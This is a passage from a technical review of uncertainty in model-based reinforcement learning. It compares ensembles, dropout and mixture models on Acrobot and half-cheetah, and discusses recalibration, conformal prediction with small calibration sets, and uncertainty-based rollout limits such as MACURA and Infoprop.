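Okada and Taniguchi compared an ensemble on half-cheetah with ordinary dropout and with α-dropout, which replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with an α-divergence. All three used the same planner. The ensemble did much better, while both dropout models converged to worse behaviour. Okada and Taniguchi concluded that a posterior approximation has to cover several peaks.

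That is a lot to conclude from a preliminary test on one task, reported only as learning curves. As the one-weight example showed, fixed-rate dropout also adds spread that doesn't shrink as data accumulates, which is a disadvantage on half-cheetah, where episodes quickly supply tens of thousands of transitions. This would do less harm after ten cart-pole episodes, when the model ought to be uncertain. The result is a good reason to prefer ensembles on half-cheetah, but it doesn't show which method is better with 250 transitions.

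Okada and Taniguchi also found that how the planner uses the spread matters a great deal. If plan A earns 10 with every particle, and plan B earns 16 with half of them and 0 with the rest, a planner that averages over particles chooses A, by 10 to 8. A planner that counts how many particles earn more than 12 chooses B. With one fixed ensemble on half-cheetah, averaging over particles first gave a return of 11,843, and scoring each particle separately gave 5,603. With a second planning method, the returns were 9,765 and 2,789. The planner that scored particles separately could exploit the network with the most optimistic predictions.

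Planning with an ensemble is slow. With 500 action sequences, 20 particles, 30 steps and five rounds, choosing one action takes 1.5 million network predictions. Okada and Taniguchi measured about 55 milliseconds per round on a graphics card, or more than a quarter of a second per action. A robot that takes 30 actions per second has 33 milliseconds to choose each one.

### Many models and one planner on Acrobot

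Kégl, Hurtado and Thomas (2021), in *Model-Based Micro-Data Reinforcement Learning*, ran a more controlled comparison with much less data. They used Acrobot, the two-link pendulum from the hidden-parameter experiments. Its motor can push in either direction or do nothing, and the reward at each step is the height of the tip, from 0 when hanging to 4 when upright. They chose actions at random in the first episode, and after every 200-step episode they retrained the model on all the data so far.

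Every model used the same deliberately simple planner. At each step it drew 100 random sequences of ten actions, simulated them and took the first action of the best one. For models with stochastic predictions, it averaged five simulated trajectories per sequence. The score is the average reward per step in the second half of training, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is what the same planner achieves with the true equations of motion. A stronger planner with the true equations would reach about 1.1.

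The task had two versions. In the smooth version, the model predicted the sine and cosine of each angle. In the raw version, it predicted the angles themselves, which jump from π to −π when a link passes through upright. The table gives the score and the number of steps needed to reach 70% of the optimum. "Mean only" models return only the mean of their predicted distribution.

| Model | Smooth: score | Smooth: steps to 70% | Raw: score | Raw: steps to 70% |
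|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on squared error, fixed variance | 0.947 | 1,600 | 0.612 | 14,070 |
| The same, mean only | 0.963 | 1,440 | 0.703 | 5,660 |
| Network with one Gaussian | 0.982 | 1,400 | 0.730 | 3,320 |
| The same, mean only | 0.987 | 1,300 | not reported | not reported |
| Network with a mixture of ten Gaussians | 0.977 | 1,340 | 0.963 | 1,680 |
| The same, mean only | 0.986 | 1,300 | 0.709 | 3,960 |
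| PETS | 0.992 | 1,040 | 0.715 | 7,260 |
| PETS, mean only | 0.995 | 840 | not reported | not reported |

On the smooth version, PETS reached 70% of the optimum after about five episodes, and its mean-only variant after about four. Their final scores are equal within the margin of error, but the difference in speed is larger than the stated 90% intervals. The speed measure averages over five neighbouring episodes, so these counts are precise to within an episode or two at best.

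Both versions of PETS learned faster than any single network. Kégl and colleagues suggest that training on resampled data makes a model more robust when it has only hundreds of points. Their single networks were also at a disadvantage early on, because Kégl and colleagues had tuned the settings on 5,000 points. The mean-only version of PETS still uses five networks, and averaging their predictions cancels some of their errors. Its success is therefore evidence that ensembles predict better than single networks, whether or not the planner uses their disagreement.

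By retraining after every short episode, Kégl and colleagues reached 70% with a quarter to half of the data that an earlier implementation of PETS needed.

### Angles that jump

The ranking was different on the raw version. The network with a mixture of ten Gaussians scored 0.963 and a variant that predicted all the variables together scored 0.968, while PETS scored only 0.715.

When a link is almost exactly upright, its next angle may be recorded as 3.1 or −3.1, depending on a tiny difference in its present state that the model can't resolve from limited data. If half of the similar transitions in the dataset went each way, the best single Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3.1. An angle of 0 means the link is hanging straight down, so the mean prediction for an upright link has the worst possible reward. Only about 3% of the Gaussian's probability lies within 0.1 of either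 outcome, compared with 95% for a mixture of two narrow Gaussians, one at each outcome, with standard deviations of 0.05.

An ensemble of single Gaussians has the same problem, because each resampled dataset contains transitions of both kinds. All five networks therefore fit nearly the same broad Gaussian around 0, and combining them changes little. The ensemble would have two peaks only if some networks were trained mostly on one outcome and the others mostly on the other.

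A posterior over functions could also represent the jump by having each function jump at a slightly different point, so for a link near upright, some functions would predict 3.1 and others −3.1. It is easier for the networks in PETS to raise their predicted variance and treat the jump as noise. Kégl and colleagues did not test any network with a posterior over its weights, so it is unknown whether a BNN would do better on the raw angles. A natural candidate to test would be a BNN with Depeweg and colleagues' random input, which captured the two outcomes at the waterfall.

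Predicting a single value doesn't help either. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling (2026)* shows that deterministic models trained on squared error predict an average that matches no real future, like the canoe's mean position at the waterfall. On the raw angles, the mixture network's score fell from 0.963 to 0.709 when the planner used only its mean.

Huang (2026), in *MDN-VJEPA*, likewise found that planning with the whole mixture gave substantially better decisions than planning with its average in simulations where the future can branch, as when a robot may pass an obstacle on the left or right. Huang also points out that a rollout has to stay with one branch, because a model that chooses a branch separately at each step can simulate a robot that goes left, then right, then left again. The effect on trajectories resembles that of TS1, where a particle changes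 networks from one step to the next.

The simplest fix for Acrobot, though, is to change what the model predicts. Predicting the sines and cosines of the angles instead of the raw angles raised the score of PETS from 0.715 to 0.992. Mixtures are more useful when no change of coordinates removes the jump, for example when a robot's foot either catches on a step or clears it.

### Likelihood in training, the mean in planning

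On the smooth version, the best deterministic predictions came from networks trained to output a distribution. The network trained on squared error scored 0.963 when it returned its mean, and the network trained on a Gaussian likelihood scored 0.987. The difference is small but larger than the margin of error. In a separate test on recorded data, both explained more than 99.8% of the variation one step ahead. Ten steps ahead, the squared-error network explained 79% and the likelihood network explained 87%, although the error margin on the 79% is 11 points.

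Kégl and colleagues suggest that letting the variance depend on the input acts as a regulariser that slows the growth of errors, but they don't have an explanation for it. One possibility is that the likelihood gives less weight to transitions the network can't fit, such as those near the chaotic upright position, so those transitions distort the rest of the function less. Seitzer and colleagues found that the same weighting did harm, because the neglected transitions were the important ones. Whether this weighting helps probably depends on whether the hard transitions can be learned from the data.

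Kégl and colleagues also measured calibration on the same test data, as the largest gap between a predicted probability level and the observed fraction of outcomes below it. The single-Gaussian network's gap was 0.08 one step ahead and 0.09 ten steps ahead. The ten-step test used only 100 starting points, so even a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.09. The fixed-variance network was clearly worse, at 0.19 ten steps ahead. They did not report this measure for PETS. Calibration made little difference to the planner, since the single-Gaussian network did slightly better when the planner ignored its variance.

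### Can planning do without uncertainty?

Kégl and colleagues conclude that a planner needs only the mean prediction, unless the system requires a predictive distribution with several peaks. They acknowledge that this may be true only of Acrobot. Their version of Acrobot also had no noise, and the conclusion looks doubtful for noisy systems. When Chua and colleagues added random noise to the actions on the cart-pole, consistent performance generally required both the ensemble of Gaussian networks and a simulation that carried the uncertainty forward. In a separate test on half-cheetah, deterministic predictions also did badly when the planner looked too far ahead.

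Two cart-pole results seem to contradict the Acrobot finding. Deep PILCO failed without dropout, and PILCO failed every test when Deisenroth and colleagues removed the variance from its Gaussian process. The Deep PILCO result is weaker evidence against the Acrobot finding, because removing dropout took away the model's main protection against overfitting, while the Acrobot models that ignored their variance kept some protection through resampling or likelihood training.

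The Gaussian process result is harder to dismiss, but PILCO needed its variance to get a usable slope from a cost that is almost flat far from the goal. If the predicted tip of the pole is 1 m from the goal in one dimension, the slope is 0.005 per metre. If the same prediction has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the slope of the expected cost is 0.29 per metre, more than 50 times steeper. This need doesn't arise on Acrobot, where the reward rises with height everywhere, or with a planner that compares random action sequences, because it doesn't use slopes.

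The planner on Acrobot also had little opportunity to exploit errors in the model. It compared only 100 of the 59,049 possible action sequences, looked ten steps ahead, and replanned from the real state after each step. Deep PILCO ran 1,000 steps of policy optimisation against a fixed model before it collected any new data. Mean predictions that were adequate for the limited search on Acrobot could still mislead a longer optimisation. The Acrobot study also provides little evidence about the first episode, since its smoothed learning curves begin at step 600.

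*All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal (2025)* proves that, under certain conditions, a deterministic model exists that leads to optimal decisions even in a random system. For example, if an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, a model that always predicts a state worth 5 will rank that action correctly. But the average of the two possible states may not be worth 5. In Acrobot, averaging the raw angles of two upright positions can give a hanging one. Finding the right state to predict requires knowing what states are worth, which an agent with a few episodes of data has yet to learn.

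Methods for larger problems have not settled the question. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) reports that DreamerV3 uses random transitions, while MuZero and TD-MPC2 use deterministic ones trained to predict value. In *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control*, Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues (2025) note that TD-MPC2 outperforms DreamerV3 by a wide margin on continuous control. Their model gives a probability to each of a fixed set of possible next states, so it can represent a distribution with several peaks. They found that training it as a classifier had benefits over regression, and that it was competitive with both earlier methods. Their comparison changes the representation of the state as well as the randomness, so it doesn't isolate the value of uncertainty.

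The recent experiment closest in design to the Acrobot study is in *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026), which also used the same planner with several models. A simulated robot had to cross an arena with moving obstacles, using distance sensors that gave it only partial information. All the models trained on the same 200 episodes, about 57,000 transitions.

| Model | Prediction error, ten steps ahead | Average reward | Episodes ending in a collision |
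|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with a random hidden state | 0.720 | −1.97 | 12% |
| Ensemble of three physics-based networks | 0.898 | −4.49 | 38% |
| One physics-based network | 1.176 | −2.54 | 18% |
| Plain network | 1.470 | −2.15 | 14% |

The three single models gave equivalent rewards, within a margin of one reward unit, despite a twofold difference in error. The ensemble predicted better than the network it was built from, but planning with it worked much worse, for reasons that are unclear. Increasing the data from 25 to 400 episodes cut the plain network's error from 3.42 to 1.01 but left its reward almost unchanged.

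Wang then penalised plans on which the model was uncertain, and collisions rose from 26% to 34%. The model's uncertainty was low near moving obstacles, because their motion is predictable once the robot has seen them, so the penalty did not steer the robot away from them. The starting rate of 26% matches none of the four models in the table, so the two experiments must have differed in more than the penalty. Wang limits the claim to partly observed systems with abrupt costs such as collisions, and says that in smooth, fully observed tasks, more accurate models do plan better and uncertainty penalties work more as intended. Acrobot with sines and cosines is such a task, and the more accurate models did plan slightly better on it.

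## Recalibrating a learned model on held-out data

A correction fitted after training can repair error bars that are too narrow or too wide, whatever kind of model produced them. Malik and colleagues add such a correction, called recalibration, to the model-based cycle:

1. After each episode, split all the transitions so far into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the transition model to the training set.
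3. For each calibration transition, compute $u_t = F_{s_t,a_t}(s'_t)$, the probability that the model gave to values at or below the one observed.
4. For each level $p$, compute $\hat P(p)$, the fraction of the $u_t$ that are at most $p$, and fit a rising curve $R$ to these fractions.
5. Replace every forecast $F$ with $R(F)$, and improve the policy in the corrected model.

The method comes from Kuleshov and colleagues. In their example, only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the model's 95% point, so recalibration makes that value the 80% point. Each state variable gets its own correction curve, which can be a sigmoid or an isotonic regression (the best-fitting curve that never decreases).

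The overconfident model from the first section can serve as a small example. At the levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, its reliability curve had observed fractions of 0.25, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.75. Let $R$ join these points with straight lines, starting at 0 and ending at 1. To find the corrected 10% point, look for the level at which 10% of outcomes fell below the forecast, which is 0.04. If the forecasts are Gaussian, the corrected points, in predicted standard deviations from the mean, are:

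| Probability of a lower outcome | Original forecast | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.28 | −1.75 |
| 25% | −0.67 | −1.28 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 1.75 |

The corrected 80% interval is 37% wider, and the reliability curve for the same 20 transitions now lies on the diagonal. Because the correction was fitted to those transitions, this is not evidence that it worked. Malik and colleagues advise checking on a third data set, which here would probably show that the interval is still too narrow. If the errors were Gaussian with 1.9 times the predicted standard deviation, which would closely match all five observed fractions, the corrected interval would contain only 64% of outcomes. The correction is least reliable in the tails, where few outcomes fall.

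The curve also depends only on the stated probability, not on the state, so it cannot fix calibration errors that cancel between different parts of the state space.

On the eight regression datasets described earlier, recalibration cut the dropout network's calibration error by a factor of about 2.4 to 12. It made Bayesian linear regression slightly worse on two of them. Kuleshov and colleagues fitted the curve to the training data and saw no significant overfitting. Doing this after one cart-pole episode would be risky, because a large network can fit the episode almost exactly, and the tiny training errors would make its error bars look too wide.

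### What the value theorem assumes

Malik and colleagues justify recalibration with a theorem that, for a system with discrete states, a policy $\pi$ has the same value under the true dynamics and under any calibrated model $\hat T$. In their appendix, they specify that the model must be calibrated on states from the stationary distribution $\sigma_\pi$ (the long-run share of time the policy spends in each state), actions from $\pi$, and next states from the real system.

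The reason is short. Averaged over that data, a calibrated model predicts each next state $y$ as often as it occurs:

$$\sum_s \sigma_\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \hat T(y \mid s,a) = \sigma_\pi(y).$$

A simulation that starts from $\sigma_\pi$ therefore keeps that distribution at every step, as the real system does, and collects the same average reward. The theorem does not cover the value from a particular starting state. It also suits the cart-pole poorly, because a 25-step episode that starts with the pole hanging down ends long before the state distribution becomes stationary.

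The most restrictive premise is that $\sigma_\pi$ belongs to the policy under evaluation, but the calibration data comes from earlier policies, and the policy search is meant to find a different one.

Suppose the policy that collected the data pushes gently half of the time, hard 45% of the time and very hard 5% of the time, and that these pushes succeed with probability 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2. A model that cannot tell the two stronger pushes apart predicts 0.74 for both. It is perfectly calibrated, because 74% of the pushes given that probability succeed. It also predicts the old policy's overall success rate of 72% exactly. But if a very hard push earns slightly more when it succeeds, the policy search will choose it every time, and the success rate will be 20%. More held-out data from the old policy would not reveal the problem.

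The new policy can also reach state-action pairs that the old data doesn't cover. In the linear example from the section on the first episode, the posterior-mean model predicts the old policy's data almost perfectly, so recalibrating on that data would barely change it. The model predicts that its best policy, $u = 2.5x$, will bring a state of 1 to 0, with a 90% interval of ±0.82 from the known noise. The real average outcome is 2.25, and the interval contains the outcome 0.2% of the time.

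Repeating the cycle helps because the new policy's episode is added to the data. However, the calibration set then mixes data from all the policies so far. With ten episodes and a random split, the latest policy supplies only a tenth of the points used to fit the recalibration curve.

### Half-cheetah and a shop's inventory

Malik and colleagues tested recalibration on a variant of PETS that refits a Gaussian to the particles at every step. They added a sigmoid curve for each state variable and refitted it after every episode on a separate calibration set. On half-cheetah, the recalibrated version came close to the best known performance at about 180,000 steps, using half the data of the previous leading method. On the other two tasks, it did at least as well as the original.

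The model is an ensemble rather than a BNN with a distribution over weights, and 180,000 steps is 720 times the data in ten cart-pole episodes. The early cart-pole results are more relevant. In the early episodes, the recalibrated model's error bars were better calibrated and much tighter around the true next state than the uncorrected model's, and its returns were higher. Later the two models' error bars were almost the same. This suggests that recalibration matters most when data is scarce, although the evidence is a plot of one output variable and a set of learning curves. The tighter error bars also suggest that the uncorrected ensemble's intervals were too wide at first and that the correction narrowed them.

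The inventory task used a dropout BNN. Each day an agent orders perishable goods for a shop, and it loses reward for every unit that spoils and every unit of demand it cannot meet. The network forecast sales of 100 items over the next five days, using more than two years of records from an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. The planner compared 5,000 random sequences of orders. The test covered the three months after those records.

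| | Recalibrated BNN | Original BNN | Order 1.5 times expected demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units wasted | 7,466 | 3,148 | 13,699 |
| Units of unmet demand | 9,327 | 17,358 | 11,817 |
| Reward | −16,793 | −20,506 | −25,516 |

The gain is 14% in the paper's text but 18% according to the rewards in its table. With the original network, the planner ordered too little. Recalibration more than doubled the waste and cut unmet demand almost in half. Part of the gain may have come from higher forecasts rather than better error bars, because the recalibration curve can change a forecast's middle as well as its width.

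The task also avoids the main difficulty with the theorem. The shop's orders do not affect demand, and the test used the recorded sales regardless of what the agent ordered, so a new policy faces the same demand as the old one. The result is good evidence for recalibration when the policy cannot shift the model's inputs, but on a cart-pole every change of policy shifts them.

In an earlier inventory experiment with one item in four stores, Kuleshov and colleagues found smaller differences. The recalibrated network earned \$61,690, compared with \$60,894 for an ensemble and \$60,082 for a dropout network with learned rates. They did not report what the same network earned without recalibration.

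Malik and colleagues used less data in a third test, on contextual bandits. In these one-step problems, the agent sees a description of the situation, picks an option and receives a reward. Their agent had 2,000 decisions to learn from and always picked the option with the highest upper confidence limit. Recalibration made no difference on synthetic data that matched the agent's linear model. On four real datasets, where the linear model was wrong, recalibration raised the total reward by between 17% and 191%.

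Malik and colleagues acknowledge that an uncalibrated model can be good enough if it ranks the agent's actions correctly. This may explain why calibration made little difference to the planner in Kégl and colleagues' Acrobot study.

### Calibration and policy quality in offline learning

Calibration probably matters more when the policy's reward depends directly on the model's error bars. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in offline learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed dataset. They used MOPO, which subtracts a multiple of the model's uncertainty from each simulated reward so that the policy avoids places where the model may be wrong.

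They compared three models on Hopper: one network with a Gaussian output, an ensemble of such networks, and an autoregressive model, which predicts the state variables one at a time and uses each prediction as an input when predicting the next. The table gives the one-step calibration gap, which Kégl and colleagues also used on Acrobot. The policy score is 0 for an untrained policy and 100 for a fully trained one.

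| Dataset collected by | Model | Calibration gap | Policy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half-trained policy | Autoregressive | 0.056 | 67 |
| | One Gaussian network | 0.117 | 33 |
| | Ensemble | 0.233 | 14 |
| All policies up to the half-trained one | Autoregressive | 0.065 | 71 |
| | One Gaussian network | 0.120 | 33 |
| | Ensemble | 0.190 | 29 |
| An untrained policy | Autoregressive | 0.134 | 31 |
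| | One Gaussian network | 0.146 | 18 |
| | Ensemble | 0.217 | 32 |

On the first two datasets, models with better one-step calibration also produced better policies. Benechehab and colleagues attribute the ensemble's overly wide error bars to adding the networks' disagreement to variances that were already about right. The link between calibration and policy quality did not hold on the untrained policy's data, where the worst-calibrated model tied for the best score.

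The autoregressive model produced the best policies even though its ten-step predictions were worse than the single network's. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that the policy learner used only one-step predictions, so errors in longer predictions did not affect it.

The evidence for calibration is suggestive but limited. With only three models, chance alone would put them in the expected order one time in six. The policy scores come from three runs each and vary a lot. Benechehab and colleagues also note that they measured calibration on the recorded data and not on the states the new policy visits, which is the same gap as in the theorem's premises. They changed the type of model instead of recalibrating one, so we don't know whether recalibrating the ensemble would have improved its policies. Most of the datasets held between one and two million steps, so holding out a tenth still left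 ample training data.

### One episode's worth of calibration data

One cart-pole episode has 25 transitions. If they were independent, a calibrated 90% interval would contain 22.5 outcomes on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. An interval that actually covers 80% would contain 20, with a standard deviation of 2. If we call a model overconfident when its 90% interval contains 19 outcomes or fewer, we wrongly reject a calibrated model 3% of the time and detect one with 80% coverage only 38% of the time. Telling the two apart reliably takes about 100 independent points.

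Correcting an interval takes less data than checking whether it is calibrated. Split conformal prediction, a method closely related to recalibration, sorts the $n$ absolute errors on the calibration set from smallest to largest and uses the one at rank $\lceil 0.9(n+1) \rceil$ as the half-width of a 90% interval. With 25 errors, this is the second largest. With eight or fewer, the rank exceeds $n$, and the method gives an infinite interval.

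*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that with independent data, the coverage obtained from one calibration set is a single draw from a beta distribution. With 25 points, the mean coverage is 92% and the standard deviation is 5 points. With nine points, the mean is 90%, but coverage falls below 80% about one time in seven. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that small calibration sets need a guarantee about the one interval in use, not about the average over many calibration sets. With 25 points, such a guarantee could be that coverage is at least 80%, with 97% confidence.

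So 25 independent points would be enough for a useful correction, but the 25 steps of the episode are not independent. Consecutive states lie close together, and a model that is wrong at one step is usually wrong in the same direction at the next. If the hits and misses of the 90% interval have a correlation of 0.7 from one step to the next, and this correlation decays geometrically as the steps get further apart, the 25 steps carry about as much information as five independent ones, and the count of hits is 22.5 ± 3.4.

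Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, give the standard error of the observed coverage when $n$ points set the interval and $m$ later points test it. For independent errors and a miss rate of $\alpha$, it is

$$\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}\right)}.$$

If the interval is calibrated on 12 steps of an episode and tested on 13, the standard error of the measured coverage is 12 percentage points. Positive dependence between steps makes it larger. Zhai and colleagues estimate the increase by comparing coverage across blocks of consecutive steps, but a calibration set of 12 steps contains only two complete blocks of five.

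Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, explain why conformal intervals often work even on dependent data. Coverage falls by at most roughly the length of the dependence divided by the number of calibration points. If steps more than five apart are independent, their bound guarantees 89.4% coverage from a 90% interval with 1,000 calibration steps after the training data, but only 21% with 12. The real loss may be much smaller, since the bound covers the worst case. However, the bound also assumes that the series behaves the same way throughout, which is not true of a pole that starts hanging down and ends upright.

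Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested recalibration on ten 20-second episodes of a four-legged robot's motion. The model was an ensemble of five output layers on one shared network. Even one step ahead, only 16% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation of the mean, instead of 68%, and correcting this meant multiplying the standard deviation by 6.6. Singh fitted such factors on nine episodes and tested them on the tenth. The scaling restored coverage at one standard deviation but not at two, because the errors had heavy tails that no single factor could correct for. On models that Singh trained and then tested on unseen episodes, the factors gave acceptable coverage in only 72 of 180 cases.

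Singh treats the episode, not the step, as the independent unit, so keeping the coverage guarantee within ten percentage points of its target takes at least nine calibration episodes. Deep PILCO trained on ten episodes for the cart-pole, so calibration would use at least nine of them.

### Calibrating without giving up training data

The model cannot train on transitions in the calibration set. Cross-validation avoids most of this loss of training data. Kuleshov and colleagues suggest splitting the data into $K$ parts and fitting $K$ models, each trained on all but one part and calibrated on the part left out. The final forecast averages the forecasts of the $K$ models.

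*Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement* (2026) compared ways of using 200 calibration examples in a classification task. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.33 when the same examples were used for both fitting and calibration, 0.096 with a half-and-half split, and 0.076 with five-fold cross-validation. The data were not transitions, but any flexible model would be expected to calibrate poorly when the same examples are used for both steps.

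The extreme version leaves out one transition at a time. A cart-pole episode would need 25 fits of a small network, which take little compute. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes one such method, the jackknife+, whose nominal 90% interval is guaranteed to cover at least 80% of outcomes when the order of the data does not matter.

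The order of points does matter in a trajectory, and *Leave a Window Out* (Jiang, Barber and colleagues, 2026) shows that leaving out single points can then fail badly. On a simulated series of 200 points in which neighbouring points share some of their noise, the nominal 90% intervals contained the true value far less than 90% of the time, and the shortfall grew with the number of variables. The neighbours of the left-out point stay in the training set and carry information about it. In a cart-pole episode, the steps just before and after the left-out step are almost copies of it, so the error on that step would look far too small.

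Their remedy is to leave out a window of consecutive steps and measure the error on the first step in the window. The final model still trains on all the data. In the same experiment, this kept the coverage close to 90% and gave narrower intervals than a half-and-half split. With a six-step window, each fit on a cart-pole episode would use at least 19 of the 25 transitions. With several episodes, it is natural to leave out one whole episode at a time, since separate episodes share no noise.

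A handful of errors is too few to estimate a full recalibration curve, but it can be enough to estimate a single factor for the standard deviation. With $n$ independent Gaussian errors, the factor's relative error is about $1/\sqrt{2n}$, or 14% for 25 errors and 32% for five. If the correct factor is 6.6, even the estimate from five errors would improve the model.

None of these methods accounts for changes in the policy. Holding out a window of the old trajectory shows how well the model predicts that window, but the next policy may visit different states. Some newer methods, such as *HopCast* (2025), calibrate predictions over many steps, but they too learn the correction from data that earlier policies collected.

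The next episode provides calibration data from the right policy without extra interaction. Before adding the episode to its training set, the agent can compare the recorded transitions with the current model's predictions. The outcomes come from the real system, and the states are ones the policy actually visits. The check comes too late to protect the first policy, and its correction applies to a model the agent is about to refit. It can still show whether the error bars were too narrow by a factor of two or ten, which is useful to know before the next policy search.

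## Long rollouts and the limits placed on them

Recalibration changes how wide a forecast is, and the same uncertainty can also determine how far into the future a policy may train on the model. Long rollouts show a policy the delayed results of its actions, but the model's errors compound with each step and the policy can learn to exploit them. MBPO, a Dyna-style method from 2019, starts many short rollouts from recorded states and lengthens them on a fixed schedule as training goes on, from 1 step to 25 on a simulated humanoid. A fixed schedule treats the model as equally accurate everywhere, which is a poor assumption when the data covers only part of the state space.

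### Ending a rollout where the networks disagree

Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, replaced the schedule with a limit that depends on the state. Their method, MACURA, uses an ensemble of seven networks:

1. Pick a random recorded state and start a rollout there under the current policy.
2. Let one randomly chosen network predict the next state, as in trajectory sampling (TS1).
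3. Measure how much the seven networks disagree about that step.
4. If the disagreement is below a threshold $\kappa$, add the simulated transition to the policy's training data and go back to step 2. Otherwise discard it and end the rollout.
5. End every rollout after ten steps at the latest.

MACURA measures the disagreement between each pair of networks by fusing their two Gaussians into one and averaging the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two from the fused Gaussian. If both networks predict the same variance $\sigma^2$ and their means differ by $d$, the disagreement is $d^2/(8\sigma^2)$. A difference of 0.1 between the means therefore gives a disagreement of 0.125 when the predicted noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 12.5 when the standard deviation is 0.01.

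MACURA adjusts the threshold automatically in each round. It finds the level of disagreement that 95% of the rollouts stay below on their first step, averages this level over all rounds so far, and multiplies the average by a factor that has to be tuned for each task.

A bound on the return explains the ten-step cap. Let $\Delta$ be the largest total variation distance, within the trusted region, between the model's distribution over next states and the system's (0 if they are identical, 1 if they do not overlap). Let $r_{\max}$ be the largest reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. For a rollout that stays in the region until step $T$,

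$$\eta(\pi) \ge \hat\eta(\pi) - 2\,r_{\max} \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\,(t+1)\,\Delta.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, the subtracted term is 12% of the largest possible return at $T = 10$ and 85% at $T = 100$. Even for a model this accurate, the bound guarantees almost nothing over 100 steps because it assumes the worst error at every step.

On five simulated robots, MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO on most tasks, especially on the ant and the humanoid, and often ended with better policies than the model-free learner it was built on. The learning curves showing these gains are averaged over five runs of 125,000 to 400,000 real steps. Setting the threshold too high led to model exploitation, and setting it too low also made training unstable, probably because the simulated data became so narrow that the networks estimating future reward overfitted it.

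The smallest test of the uncertainty measure used a simulated pendulum. Frauenknecht and colleagues trained an ensemble on 1,700 transitions from ten runs of 170 steps, and its members disagreed least in the states where the ensemble's predictions were closest to the truth. An earlier measure, which compared one random network with the rest, was overconfident near the upright position. However, all ten runs started in the same state and used the same controller, and the researchers compared disagreement with error only for the actions that this controller would take. The test therefore covers unfamiliar states but not untried actions, which caused the wrong predictions in the linear example.

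### Removing ignorance from the simulated noise

Even when the networks agree well enough for a rollout to continue, trajectory sampling adds their remaining disagreement to the simulated noise at every step. In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) gave the random-walk example from the section on ensembles, where trajectory sampling overstated the spread. Each step of the walk adds the action and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and they trained five networks on 1,000 runs of 100 steps. The networks probably disagreed because they had only two hidden units each and trained for only four passes over the data. A lack of data is a much less likely cause, since 100,000 transitions should be plenty for such a simple function.

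Their remedy, Infoprop, treats the ensemble like several noisy sensors that all measure the same thing. For one state variable, a step works like this:

1. Fuse the predictions. If network $e$ of $E$ predicts mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, the fused variance and mean are
$$\bar\sigma^2 = \Big(\frac{1}{E}\sum_e \frac{1}{\sigma_e^2}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \bar\mu = \bar\sigma^2\,\frac{1}{E}\sum_e \frac{\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2}.$$
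2. Estimate the spread due to ignorance, $\sigma_\Delta^2 = \frac{1}{E}\sum_e (\mu_e - \bar\mu)^2$.
3. Draw a candidate next state $\hat s$ from a random network, as trajectory sampling does.
4. Pull the candidate towards the fused mean. With $K = \bar\sigma^2/(\bar\sigma^2 + \sigma_\Delta^2)$, draw the next state from a Gaussian with mean $\bar\mu + K(\hat s - \bar\mu)$ and variance $v = (1-K)\,\bar\sigma^2$.
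5. Compute the entropy of that Gaussian, $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e\,v)$ minus a constant. This is the information lost in the step.
6. End the rollout if the loss in this step exceeds one limit, or if the total loss so far exceeds another. Otherwise return to step 1.

Infoprop applies two limits to each state variable separately. The first is the value that 99% of the recorded transitions stay below. The second is 100 times the value that only 1% stay below, so a rollout can run for about 100 steps if the model's uncertainty is very low at every step.

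The cart with slipping wheels from the first section illustrates the correction. The noise variance is 0.01, and the variance of the networks' means is 0.005 for the familiar push and 0.30 for the untried one.

| | Familiar push | Untried push |
|---|---|---|
| Variance under trajectory sampling | 0.015 | 0.31 |
| Variance under Infoprop, over many draws | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| $K$ | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Variance $v$ in step 4 | 0.0033 | 0.0097 |

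This is an improvement for the familiar push. On a random walk with these numbers, trajectory sampling gives a standard deviation of 0.61 after 25 steps, while the true value is 0.50. For the untried push, Infoprop on its own would be dangerous because it would simulate a speed of 2.0 ± 0.1 m/s when the four networks' predictions ranged from 1.2 to 2.6. The only protection then is to end the rollout, and the larger $v$ is the signal to do so.

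That signal depends on the predicted noise, because $v$ can never exceed $\bar\sigma^2$. Suppose the noise estimate had collapsed, as Jordahn and colleagues observed in large networks, and the networks had learned a standard deviation of 0.01 for the untried push. Then $v$ would be at most 0.0001, far below its value for the familiar push, and Infoprop would continue the rollout. MACURA's measure divides by the variance, so the collapse would have the opposite effect on it. The Infoprop paper assumes that the model does not underestimate the noise and is unbiased inside the trusted region. Both assumptions are hardest to satisfy when data is scarce.

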